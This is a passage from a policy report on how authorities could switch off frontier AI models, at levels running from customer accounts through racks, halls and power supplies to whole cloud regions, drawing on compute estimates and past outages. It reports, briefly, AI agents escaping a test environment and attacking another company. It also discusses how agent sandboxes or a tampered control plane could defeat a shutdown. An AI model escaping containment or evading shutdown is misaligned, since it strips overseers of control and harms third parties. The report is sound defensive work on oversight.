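AWS also serves frontier models from GovCloud, its separate regions for American government and regulated work. AWS (2026) added Claude Fable 5.1 there on 1 September, and AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announces two of OpenAI's models there. Global routing uses only commercial regions. An official who had a model removed from all of those would still have to stop it in GovCloud, where closing a whole region could stop government systems.

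Google's equivalent of Bedrock is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which Hodge reported had replaced Vertex AI. It offers Google's Gemini models, Claude and about 200 others. Google Cloud warns that it may process requests sent to the platform's global address in any of its locations worldwide, though the customer's stored data stays in the location the customer chose. Claude is also available through regional and multi-region addresses, but Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* recommends the global one.

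Microsoft's service, Foundry, follows the same pattern. Under Microsoft's definitions, quoted in a column by Timewell, a "global" deployment may use any region of Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and a "data zone" deployment stays within the United States, the European Union or Asia Pacific. A standard regional deployment stays within the geography the customer specifies. A deployment's address may not show where its requests are answered. InfoQ (2026) described a Claude deployment with a Swedish address whose requests Microsoft could send to the United States.

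Those customers would still depend on the Swedish region. Microsoft warns that an interruption in a deployment's primary region affects all traffic that first goes there, even under global routing. The region where requests enter can therefore be a single point of failure for customers whose answers come from another continent. Closing it would cut them off but leave the model running for everyone else.

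Some customers let Foundry's model router choose a model for each request. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reported in August that the router's choices now included Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. A company that uses the router might find it hard to predict whether a shutdown of one developer's models would affect it.

### One model, several operators

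The same model may run on several separate sets of machines, under different operators. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service that customers buy through AWS but Anthropic runs, whereas AWS runs Claude on Bedrock. The Anthropic-run service has its own capacity, separate from Bedrock and Anthropic's direct service, and Anthropic says customers can fail over from one to another.

Despite the name "Claude Platform on AWS", Anthropic may run the model outside AWS for customer workspaces created before 18 September 2026. Newer workspaces use AWS infrastructure.

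Tech Wire Asia (2026) found a similar split at Microsoft, where Foundry customers can choose Claude hosted on Azure or by Anthropic. In the Azure version, Microsoft supplies the machines but Anthropic runs the inference. OpenAI's own products can also get their answers from Amazon's machines. Customers can set ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex to use GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

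Spreading capacity this way helps customers through an ordinary fault. It also limits the effect of persuading even a whole cloud company to stop running a model.

### Sharing a region without sharing a hall

If Claude Opus 5 runs in Northern Virginia, it shares a region with many companies' websites and databases. A region has several data centres, so the chips could be in a building of their own or in the same building as a bank's servers. In their customer documentation, AWS, Google and Microsoft describe routing by region or geography, but do not identify the building or hall, or what else is in it.

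AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes the software that runs models on Bedrock as drawing on "unified pools" of capacity. The phrase probably means that many AI customers share the same AI chips, but it does not show whether those chips share a room with ordinary servers.

Microsoft runs Claude on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra systems, in which full racks of AI chips work together over a specialised network. These racks need far more power and cooling than ordinary servers, so a cloud company has good reason to put them in separate rooms, though those rooms can still share a building's power supply, cooling plant or network connections. AI and ordinary work might therefore be separable, and anyone deciding whether to close a region should ask the cloud company whether they are.

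### How much computing each developer uses

Epoch AI's estimates of total capacity help show how much of each developer's work could be done outside the known campuses. The estimates, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), are for the end of 2025 and cover research, training and inference combined. Epoch AI puts the chance that each true figure lies within the range shown at 90%.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main source of capacity |
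|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The evidence behind these numbers varies in quality. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity and converts this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales. As a check, it also estimates the number from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. This gives 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the first estimate.

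The Anthropic estimate has a weaker foundation, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that its competitor had 1.4 gigawatts. The calculation for Google DeepMind depends on how Google divides its chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to Google Cloud, which rents out chips and also serves Gemini to businesses. Epoch AI then guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

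DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Google had roughly 3.4 million H100e running, and 46% of that is about 1.6 million. Epoch AI says the two percentages involve significant guesswork, which is why the range for DeepMind is so wide. The documentation gives a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000, because it allows for the chance that a second group of chips at Colossus 2 was already working by December.

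The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at about 16 million at the time, so these developers probably used less than half of it. An order to switch off every AI chip in a cloud region could therefore stop a lot of AI work unrelated to these developers, such as smaller companies' models or a hospital's image analysis.

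Cloud partners own virtually all the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so where these partners put chips largely determines how separate the two developers' work is from everyone else's.

### Why "training campus" is often the wrong name

Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 computing capacity roughly evenly between inference and research and development, with about 900,000 H100e for each. The inference half excludes the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's high estimate for those machines is a quarter of the size of OpenAI's fleet. If that estimate is right, inference made up about 60% of all the computing devoted to OpenAI's models.

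Most of the research half probably didn't go to training models for release either. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three developers spent on the final training runs of their released models with their total spending on research computing. The final runs made up 9.6% of that total for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

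If OpenAI's proportion was similar in 2025, the final runs took about 5% of its total capacity. This figure is rough because it combines data from two years, and Denain and Wu measured spending rather than computing operations. Even if the true share were three times as large, a "training campus" would spend most of its time on other work unless its owner reserved it for final runs.

The name can therefore mislead someone planning a shutdown. A campus built for training may be serving the public, as Colossus 1 does now that Anthropic uses it. Or it may be running thousands of small experiments, in which case closing it would slightly delay many projects instead of interrupting one famous model.

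### The ordinary services behind an AI product

AI chips generate a chatbot's answers, but ordinary servers identify its users and store their conversations and files. A developer whose models run on a dedicated campus may still rely on a cloud region for those servers.

Anthropic's AWS-based service is a well-documented example. AWS checks each customer's login, and its identity service creates the credential sent with each request to Anthropic. For newer workspaces, AWS infrastructure also stores the prompts, outputs and files. Customers who want to control how their data is encrypted must keep the key in AWS's key service, in the same region as their workspace. If that region closed, these customers could lose access to Claude and to their stored work, even if the chips answering their requests were in another state.

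On Microsoft's Foundry, customers can log in to Claude through Entra ID, which many companies also use for email and office software. A fault in a shared login system, or in another part of the control plane, can therefore stop an AI service even if every AI chip is still working.

Agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks, depend even more on ordinary computers. When a coding agent writes and tests a program, AI chips generate the code, but a general-purpose processor usually runs it. The program runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what it can reach. Google Cloud offers code execution for agents in ordinary regions including South Carolina, Northern Virginia and Oregon. It also hosts agents' sessions and long-term memory in ordinary regions.

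A model and the code it writes can run in different countries. In Anthropic's direct service, one setting controls where the model runs and another controls where Anthropic stores data and executes code. By default the model may run anywhere, but the only option for storage and code execution is currently the United States. Customers of Anthropic's managed agents can also supply their own sandboxes, so that the code runs on computers Anthropic does not control.

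Closing an AI campus would therefore not necessarily stop everything an agent had started. A program already running on an ordinary server does not need the model to continue. On Claude Platform on AWS, an agent's session can run for up to six hours without user input before someone has to renew its access. Anthropic's direct service has no such limit. If an agent had been copying files or attacking another company's computers, the authorities might have to find and stop its sandboxes as well as the model. Many sandboxes would be in the shared regions that a dedicated campus was supposed to keep out of a shutdown.

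### What the contracts add

The contracts for this capacity are large, but the reported figures are mostly in dollars or gigawatts. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. The Amazon expansion was meant to have one gigawatt of Trainium chips running within the year. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is unusually informative because it ties a monthly payment to named sites.

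OpenAI signed contracts worth $22 billion with CoreWeave in 2025. It added Google as a supplier that year and Amazon in February 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. These sums don't measure how much of the capacity is in buildings that also serve ordinary cloud customers.

Payments between developers and clouds are a better guide to how much inference runs on the clouds' own platforms. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of revenue from Claude. Epoch AI estimates that the partners keep 20% to 40% of sales made through them, which implies sales of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. It uses a figure of roughly $1 billion and concludes that serving the customers behind those sales took about 10% of Anthropic's computing capacity.

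That share may have grown. An OpenAI estimate from early 2026 implied that cloud platforms brought in somewhat more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI's revenue used to be one of the few clues to how much Microsoft earns by running OpenAI's models, but OpenAI has received no share of those earnings since a renegotiation in April 2026.

These platforms account for a tenth of the capacity, and they are where frontier models are most likely to share a region with unrelated companies. Some of the rest is also outside dedicated campuses, since a developer can rent chips in a cloud region for its own use.

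### Dedicated and shared capacity, developer by developer

SpaceXAI had the most separate capacity at the end of 2025. About 554,000 of its 615,000 H100e, or 90%, were at the two Colossus sites, which had no outside tenants at the time. The rest were at smaller sites or rented from cloud providers. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic, Google and the startup Reflection AI among the companies renting part of Colossus, which makes it more likely that Google is at Colossus 2. Even so, closing the sites would probably stop little ordinary cloud business.

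Amazon's New Carlisle campus had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or two-fifths of Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's total. Because that total is uncertain, the share could be anywhere from 27% to 56%. An Amazon site in Mississippi with about 200,000 more probably serves Anthropic too, which would raise the central estimate to 56%. Anthropic rented the remaining chips from Amazon and Google at other sites, which could have been shared regions or dedicated buildings. It has since added dedicated capacity at Colossus 1 and increased its use of other clouds.

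OpenAI's capacity is more scattered. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's total to more than triple during 2026, to over 5.2 million H100e. The million or so at Abilene would then be only about a fifth of it. OpenAI probably also has much of Denton and part of the Fairwater sites. Those are AI sites, so closing them would mainly hurt AI users. Nobody has published a figure for how much of the remainder is in ordinary cloud regions, and OpenAI's total excludes the capacity Microsoft and Amazon use to run models for their own customers.

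Meta's frontier AI mainly shares facilities with the company's own products. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier AI division used about half of the company's chips, with a range of 33% to 81%, and that most of the rest ran the systems that select posts and advertisements for its social networks. Meta had few outside tenants that a shutdown could disrupt, but it has been renting capacity from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, so some of its work may be moving into shared buildings.

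Google is the hardest case. DeepMind probably used between a third and two-thirds of Google's AI chips, while cloud customers and products such as search used the rest. These estimates come from a model of the whole fleet, so they cannot be applied to a single site.

Cloud companies could fill many of these gaps from records they already keep. They could use their logs to count how many of a model's requests each region answers, and their floor plans to identify what else would shut down along with the chips that answer those requests.

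## Choosing what to switch off: account, rack, building, campus or region

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that the company had cut off all its customers to make sure it complied. Many Americans therefore lost the models too, and Anthropic did not finish restoring access until 1 July.

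The collateral damage from a shutdown depends on the smallest unit that contains the whole target and that someone can switch off separately. If an AI hall has its own power switch, someone can turn it off and leave a bank's servers in the next hall running, but if the two halls share a switch, both stop.

The table lists nine such units, from smallest to largest. The times are rough estimates, measured from when the right person decides to act. Finding that person, or getting a court order, may take much longer.

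| Unit | Who can act | How quickly | What stops | Who else may lose service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's account | Whoever runs the model | Minutes or less | That customer's requests | The customer's own customers |
| Set of machines | Cloud company | Minutes | Programs on those machines | Other customers who share them |
| Rack or row | Site operator | Minutes | Tens to hundreds of AI chips | Users of a job that also runs on other racks |
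| Hall | Site operator, or anyone at an emergency button | Seconds | All computers in the room | Other tenants in the hall |
| Building | Site operator | Minutes, including backup power | All its halls | Every tenant in the building |
| Substation | Electricity company or site operator | Seconds, for grid power only | Whatever it supplies, unless backup takes over | Neighbours on the same substation |
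| Campus | All its operators together | Minutes to hours | All its buildings | Other AI developers and their users |
| Availability zone | Cloud company | Probably hours, if by power | One or more data centres | Customers with no copy in another zone |
| Cloud region | Cloud company | Probably hours, if by power | Every zone in the region | Almost all the region's customers |

### Accounts and sets of machines

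The company that runs a model, which may be the developer or a cloud company such as AWS, can refuse all requests from one account. This is the most precise option available, but one account can serve many people. Suppose a software firm sells an AI assistant to 500 dentists and sends all their requests through its own account. If the model's operator suspends the account because one dentist is misusing the assistant, the other 499 lose it too. The firm could have cut off only that dentist, because it can tell its users apart.

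The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use, end everyone's access to a model, stop its inference, and shut it down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version. The Secretary would have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

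A shutdown can be limited to one account only if someone knows which account to suspend. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face blocked the attack before learning who was behind it, and OpenAI took four more days to establish that the agents were its own. Until then, Hugging Face could not have told an official which developer to call, let alone which building to close.

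The next unit up is a set of machines. Cloud customers usually rent virtual machines, which are shares of a physical server that behave like separate computers. The cloud company can stop one customer's virtual machines and leave the others on the same server running. It can stop an agent's sandbox in the same way, whereas suspending the agent's access to the model might leave the sandbox running.

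When many customers share copies of a model, stopping the machines that serve one customer may also affect the others, so the operator would do better to suspend that customer's account. If the model itself is the danger, the operator can remove it from every machine and use the chips for something else. Customers using other models on those chips would then lose little or no service, whereas a power cut would stop service to all of them.

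### Racks and rows

A rack is a cabinet of servers. In Microsoft's Fairwater design, each one holds up to 72 AI chips and draws about 140 kilowatts. A row draws about 1,360 kilowatts, so it has nine or ten racks and roughly 700 chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the Atlanta site works out to 159 megawatts per building, enough for more than a hundred rows. Switching off one rack would remove less than a thousandth of a building's capacity.

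Losing one rack during a training run may stall thousands of chips elsewhere until the operator replaces it with a spare. Inference is disrupted less, because copies of the model on other racks can take over the requests. An operator who wants to stop a model by switching off racks must therefore know where all its copies are.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how an outsider could confirm that an operator had unplugged its AI chips but kept the rest of the data centre running. Cameras or inspectors could check the racks. If the AI chips used noticeably more power or cooling than the other computers, a fall in either could confirm that they were off without anyone entering the building. The operator could also take the chips out and stack them on a table, where they obviously could not run.

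### Why AI usually gets its own halls

A hall is a room full of racks that share power and cooling. Lockwood, who publishes technical notes on supercomputers, describes the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 as occupying four halls of 25,000 each. An operator could have shut down one of those halls and kept three-quarters of the chips running. In a shared cloud region, a hall is often the most useful unit to shut down, because AI hardware has different needs from ordinary servers and so tends to be housed in separate halls.

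Heat is one reason. Microsoft says traditional air cooling cannot cope with racks as dense as Fairwater's, so it pumps liquid through metal plates attached to the chips and then to a large cooling plant outside. A hall built for ordinary servers usually has fans and cold air but no pipes to the racks.

The wiring is different too. A rack's current equals its power divided by its voltage. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From Grid to Chip* that a one-megawatt rack, which designers are now approaching, would need about 20,000 amperes at the conventional 48 volts. Carrying that much current inside a rack would take extremely thick metal bars. At 800 volts the same rack would need only 1,250 amperes, so the industry is moving towards 800-volt supplies. Ordinary halls don't have the equipment that converts and protects these supplies.

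AI chips also need a high-speed network of their own. According to Lockwood, each server at Colossus 1 has eight AI chips, eight connections to the network between chips, and one connection to the ordinary network that links it to storage and the outside world. Long cables slow the traffic between chips, so the operator has reason to put the racks close together. Microsoft built Fairwater on two storeys partly to shorten the cables.

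The operator could also disconnect either of the two networks. Disconnecting the chip network between groups of racks would stop a large training run, which needs fast links among thousands of chips. Inference might continue, since Scher and Thiergart estimate that it can run efficiently on a few dozen to a few hundred well-connected chips. Disconnecting the ordinary network would cut off customers, though some work inside the hall might continue. Neither step would affect power or cooling in the halls next door.

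The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a 2026 bill that would pause construction, also defines an AI data centre partly by its physical equipment. A site of more than 20 megawatts would qualify if it could deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a rack, a seventh of what a Fairwater rack draws, or if it used liquid cooling for individual components. An inspector could apply this test without seeing any software, but a weather-forecasting supercomputer could also meet it.

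AI does not always have a separate hall. Microsoft's *Liquid cooling heat exchanger units* (2025) describes equipment for installing liquid-cooled AI racks in existing air-cooled data centres. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), says that AI chips often share data centres with other chips today. Smaller AI servers fit into ordinary halls more easily than Fairwater's racks do. Where a cloud company has put AI and ordinary servers in the same hall, switching off the hall would stop both. To keep the ordinary servers running, the operator would have to switch off the AI servers rack by rack.

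### Following the power to the rack

Electricity reaches a large campus through a high-voltage line, which at Fairwater Atlanta operates at 230,000 volts, according to Lockwood. Transformers in a substation lower the voltage, and underground cables take the power to the buildings. There it passes through switchgear, a set of large switches and circuit breakers that divides the supply among parts of the building. Another transformer lowers the voltage to a few hundred volts.

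The power next reaches an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over at once if the incoming power fails. A power distribution unit in each rack then feeds the rack's servers (Pilz and Heim, 2023, *Compute at Scale*). Converters inside the rack lower the voltage in stages to about one volt at the chip.

Someone can interrupt the power supply at almost every step. The electricity company can open a circuit breaker on the line or at the substation, the site operator can open the switchgear, and a technician can disconnect a rack. Each of these actions stops everything downstream unless another source supplies power there.

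Most data centres have backup power so that they can survive a blackout. If the electricity company disconnects the site, the UPS carries the computers for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the site can then run for as long as it has fuel. Some racks also have their own batteries, according to Song and colleagues. An order addressed only to the electricity company might therefore leave the AI running for hours or days. Scher and Thiergart specify that an emergency shutdown of a whole data centre must disconnect both the primary and the backup supply. They suggest that outsiders could check the shutdown by measuring the site's power draw, if they also knew what generators it had, or perhaps by thermal imaging.

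A site with its own power plant depends even less on the grid. Lockwood reports that the grid connection at Colossus 1 supplied only eight megawatts in July 2024, and that by September xAI was using portable gas generators to make up the shortfall. Cutting the grid supply then would probably have left much of the site running. The 900-megawatt plant planned for Microsoft's new campus in Abilene could create the same situation on a larger scale, depending on how the campus connects to it.

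More sites may have such plants in future. Song and colleagues note that since December 2025 Ireland's grid operator has required data centres above 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts) to provide generation on or near the site. That threshold is far below the size of any campus discussed here. PJM, a large American grid operator, has planned a faster connection route for customers that bring their own power. These rules may relieve the grid, but they mean an official who wants to stop a site will more often need the cooperation of whoever runs its power plant.

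Fairwater Atlanta is an exception in the opposite direction. Microsoft chose a location where it expects grid power to be available 99.99% of the time, with less than an hour of interruption a year. It therefore decided that the AI chips did not need on-site generators, a UPS or a second power feed. The site has some energy storage, but only to smooth rapid changes in the chips' demand, so disconnecting the grid supply should stop the chips almost at once. Microsoft's description covers only the chips, and the data storage and ordinary processors that support them may still have backup power.

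### What an emergency power-off button covers

Many computer rooms have a red emergency power-off button near the exit, mainly to protect firefighters from electrocution. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No* explains that without the button, a firefighter might trip the main breaker, which could cut power to much more than the burning room.

The American electrical code allows more flexible wiring in computer rooms that meet certain conditions, but in return it generally requires a way to disconnect the power quickly. According to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, the disconnect must cut power to the computers in the room or a designated zone, along with any cooling system that serves only that area. It must also close the dampers that stop smoke from spreading through the air ducts. The code makes an exception for certain critical operations, so not every data centre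 has a conventional emergency power-off button.

A proper emergency power-off system also disconnects the backup supplies. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* lists the UPS, batteries and generators among the things it shuts down. It therefore cuts power more completely than opening the grid connection does, but usually over a much smaller area. One server room at UC San Diego, for example, has a button at every exit, and pressing any of them turns off the whole room. A campus with dozens of halls may have dozens of separate systems and no single button for all of them.

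A room's emergency power-off button may not disconnect batteries built into the equipment. IBM's *Unit emergency power off*, which describes an older large server, says the room's button disconnects the server's internal battery only if technicians have linked the two systems. Anyone relying on such a button in an AI hall should check in advance that it disconnects the batteries in the racks.

IBM also warns that the emergency switch erases everything in the server's working memory. An AI hall would lose unfinished answers and any training progress since the model was last saved, and it could lose evidence of what the model was doing when the power was cut. The saved copies would survive in storage, so the switch would stop a model but not delete it.

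These buttons also endanger ordinary tenants. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* reports that people have pressed them by accident or as sabotage, and that industry groups campaigned for several years to have the code changed. A more convenient switch for a whole shared building would make a legitimate shutdown easier, but an accidental press would do more damage.

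### Buildings, substations and campuses

To shut down a building, its operator has to open the main switchgear and prevent the generators from taking over. Anthropic is the only known user of the 18 buildings at New Carlisle, so shutting down any of them would not stop another company's work. Shutting down a shared colocation building would stop the work of every tenant.

The whole Fairwater campus works on AI, but according to Lockwood its AI chips, its cooling plant and its storage with ordinary processors are in separate buildings. Microsoft could therefore switch off the chips and keep the storage running, which would preserve saved models, logs and customers' files.

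The substation is the first unit that an outside party can normally disconnect without entering the buildings. An electricity company could do this even if the site operator refused to help, though backup power might keep the computers running. However, what a substation supplies depends on the wiring, not on who owns the computers. It may supply two developers' buildings, or a nearby factory as well. A large site may have several substations, so disconnecting one would stop only part of it. The company would also have to consider how suddenly losing hundreds of megawatts of demand would affect the grid.

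Closing a campus may mean contacting several operators. Even if there is only one, it may need to keep a tenant's machines running. At Colossus 2, for example, SpaceX could switch off only Grok's machines and keep Claude running, provided it knew which machines were Grok's and the two models did not share equipment that had to stop.

The wording of an order can also widen the shutdown. The Senate bill counts adjacent or connected sites as one data centre if the same company or its affiliates own or operate them, however many occupants they have. If an emergency law used that definition, an order to close one "data centre" might cover Colossus 2 and its planned additions in Mississippi, along with every tenant in both.

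### Zones and regions

Opening one breaker could not cut the power to a whole cloud region. AWS (2024) explains that each of its regions has at least three availability zones, which are supposed to draw power from separate substations. To switch off a region, the cloud company would have to shut down many buildings in several places, or disconnect them through its software or network.

Closing one zone would mainly hurt customers that had saved money by using only that zone. Closing the whole region would also stop customers with copies in several zones, unless they had a working copy in another region. An official who needs to stop AI chips in one hall therefore has good reason to ask the cloud company to close only that hall, even if the company finds it simpler to think in zones.

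Google has created zones specifically for AI. Google Cloud's *AI Zones* lists two, each attached to an ordinary "parent" zone in another city. The AI zone in Austin belongs to the Dallas region, and the one in Lincoln, Nebraska, belongs to a region based in Council Bluffs, Iowa. Google limits the creation of virtual machines without AI chips in these zones and recommends that customers run other work in the standard ones. If Google switched off the Lincoln zone, most websites and databases in Council Bluffs should therefore keep running.

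Epoch AI lists no users for Google's site in Lincoln, but the document also helps to identify them. If the AI zone is at that site, as seems likely, cloud customers can rent AI chips there. Google may use some of the chips itself, and the document does not give Google's share or its customers' share.

### What a separate hall still shares

The AI zones are physically separate, but they receive software updates on the same schedule as their parent zones and sometimes share infrastructure with them. Google Cloud advises customers to keep training data and saved models in the ordinary region and to use storage in the AI zone for fast, temporary copies. Closing the ordinary region could therefore disrupt the AI zone. Closing the AI zone should do much less harm to the ordinary region, because most ordinary services depend less on AI chips than AI does on ordinary cloud services.

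The most important shared component is the control plane, the software that starts, stops, names and authorises everything in a cloud. AWS distinguishes it from the data plane, which does the customers' work. Launching a virtual machine requires the control plane, but a running machine can carry on, and even reboot, without it.

Because of this design, AI that was already running could continue even if an official ordered AWS to disable a region's control plane. AWS would lose its most precise tool for stopping that AI, and ordinary customers could not start replacement machines elsewhere in the region. An emergency plan should therefore keep the control plane working as long as people can trust it.

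Some control systems serve a single zone. AWS's *Zonal services* gives the launching of virtual machines as an example. Others cover a whole region or more. The analyst firm theCUBE Research notes that availability zones share regional control systems, the service that translates web names into network addresses, and global identity services. For AWS's commercial regions, several global control systems are in a single region, often Northern Virginia, according to BTW Media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape*. Closing that region to stop one model would be especially disruptive, because it could prevent customers elsewhere in the world from changing permissions or redirecting traffic, even though their existing servers would still be running.

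An AI site's long-distance fibre may be dedicated or shared with other services. Microsoft, whose AI sites have a dedicated network, reports laying more than 120,000 miles of new fibre across the United States in a year. Disconnecting an AI site from a dedicated network should not affect ordinary traffic. Where AI and other services use the same cables or routers, an operator would need to block the AI traffic in software, because unplugging the connection would cut off both.

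The same technicians may also look after an AI hall and a bank's servers in one building. An order that sealed the building would prevent them from repairing either. The bank's servers might run normally for days and then fail because nobody could replace a broken part. The order could avoid this by sealing only the AI hall and letting staff into the rest of the building.

### Cutting by software or by power

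Cutting off a model in software can be much more precise than cutting power, and it can also reach further. One instruction can withdraw a model from every site its operator controls, whereas opening a breaker affects only the equipment it feeds. Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026 without anyone having to close a building. The company had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

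With a software shutdown, the operator can also save its logs, warn hospitals that use the model and move them to an older version before stopping the chips. The House bill would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its monitoring data, and to notify users as far as practicable. A sudden power cut leaves little time for these steps.

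A software cut works only if the operator is willing to obey, its staff still control the relevant systems, and its records show where the model is running. Outsiders may also find it hard to confirm that every copy has stopped, because the chips in a busy hall may still be drawing power for other customers. Under the bill, the government would verify compliance through audits, monitoring data or inspections.

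A power cut relies on fewer people and much less software. It can work even if the operator refuses to cooperate or the AI has interfered with the control plane. It is also easier to verify that a hall has no power than that a program is gone. A power cut still requires a list of every site where the model is running, and someone who knows the wiring and can disconnect the backup supplies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutdown as technically fairly simple if the AI is confined to data centres, but much harder if it has spread widely to personal computers.

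The law currently gives officials little guidance on which of these to switch off. Perez finds that no US law sets out who may halt a running AI system, and argues for emergency authority to stop AI at the infrastructure level. The House bill is mainly about software. It applies to companies that operate powerful models, or systems that include them, and earn at least $500 million a year from making them available to others. It would apparently not cover a landlord or electricity company that only houses or powers the chips, so the government could still need separate authority to order a power cut.

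A serious incident may require both software and power cuts. The operator could first suspend the accounts involved and withdraw the model, while site staff identified the breakers for the halls where it had been running. If the software cut failed, staff could then switch off those halls without delay. Operators could test the plan during routine maintenance by turning off one AI hall and its backup power, then checking whether any ordinary customers lost service.

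## What past outages show about shared and dedicated sites

Accidental outages sometimes provide this kind of test. When a cable fails or a storm stops the cooling, customers discover whether they depended on the machines that stopped. Researchers call such events natural experiments because chance changes one condition, which lets people compare what happened with and without it.

Past outages are most useful to officials when they resemble a deliberate shutdown. An orderly shutdown would give the operator at least some warning, leave the equipment intact and last until someone lifted the order. None of the six outages in the table meets all three conditions.

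| Outage | Site | Cause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, October 2026 | Shared Google region | Cable fault, then a generator failure | One of three zones | About six hours |
| UAE and Bahrain, from March 2026 | Two shared Amazon regions | Drone strikes | Two of three zones in the UAE; one zone in Bahrain at first, more later | Months, and partly for good |
| Abilene, winter 2025–26 | AI campus with one user | Cold weather disrupted liquid cooling | "Several buildings" | Several days |
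| Oracle data centre, January 2026 | Unnamed site hosting TikTok | A storm cut the power | Parts of TikTok in the United States | At least two days |
| Northern Virginia, October 2025 | Shared Amazon region | Software fault | A database service, then many others | About 14½ hours |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | All regions | Faulty policy data | Requests to dozens of services | Under two hours in most regions, longer in Iowa |

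### A power cut at one London site

The London outage of 20 October 2026 is the closest match to an order to cut power at one site. The affected site houses one of the three zones in a Google cloud region, and Google Cloud (2026) published a detailed account of what went wrong.

The site normally has two main power feeds. Engineers had disconnected one for repairs, so all the computers depended on the other, and at 06:53 an underground cable outside the site failed. The generators should have started within a few minutes, before the batteries ran out. But their controllers were checking for voltage on the wrong side of the disconnected breaker, so they detected power that was not reaching the building and did not start the generators. At about 07:00 the batteries ran out and the whole zone lost power.

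Staff restored power to the halls by 08:20, but most customers did not have service again until about 13:00. The sudden power cut had interrupted many storage devices, and engineers delayed restoring other services while these recovered, to avoid losing data. An 80-minute power outage therefore caused just over six hours of disruption. In a planned shutdown, an operator could avoid much of that delay by shutting down the storage devices properly before cutting the power.

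The failure also affected customers with nothing in that zone. Software began moving work to the other two zones at 07:09, and so much arrived at once that it used up their spare capacity. Some databases were slow to fail over, and some customers could not start replacement machines. Control systems that serve the whole region were still sending requests to components in the failed zone and waiting for replies that never came. Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) advised affected customers to move their work to another zone or region if they could. This was sensible for each customer, but moving to another London zone added to the load there.

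Some safeguards had failed unnoticed before the outage. Apigee X, a Google service that manages the connections between companies' apps, is designed to keep one copy of its data in each of three zones so that it can keep working if any one fails. A misconfiguration had put two of the three copies in the zone that lost power, and some customers got errors for more than seven hours. Google's Bigtable database worked as intended, automatically switching customers with copies in several zones to a healthy one.

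Google Cloud listed 40 affected services but found no effects outside the London region. Thousands of customers of Revolut, a digital bank based in Britain, reported trouble, according to Prokerala's *Google Cloud down in London, multiple online services affected* (2026). EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (2026) reported that Revolut also listed 27 services as partly unavailable in Singapore. If the London outage was the cause, it disrupted services on another continent through Revolut's own systems while Google's data centres there were working normally.

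KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks* adds several other financial firms and some public-sector websites to the list of those affected. Lloyds and HSBC customers also had trouble that day, but EconoTimes treats those problems as separate, so they may have had another cause.

An official who closes one zone should therefore expect some harm in the zones next to it. If the shutdown could wait a few hours, the cloud company could move ordinary work out gradually and avoid the worst of the surge. Closing only the AI halls should cause a much smaller surge, because the ordinary servers would keep running.

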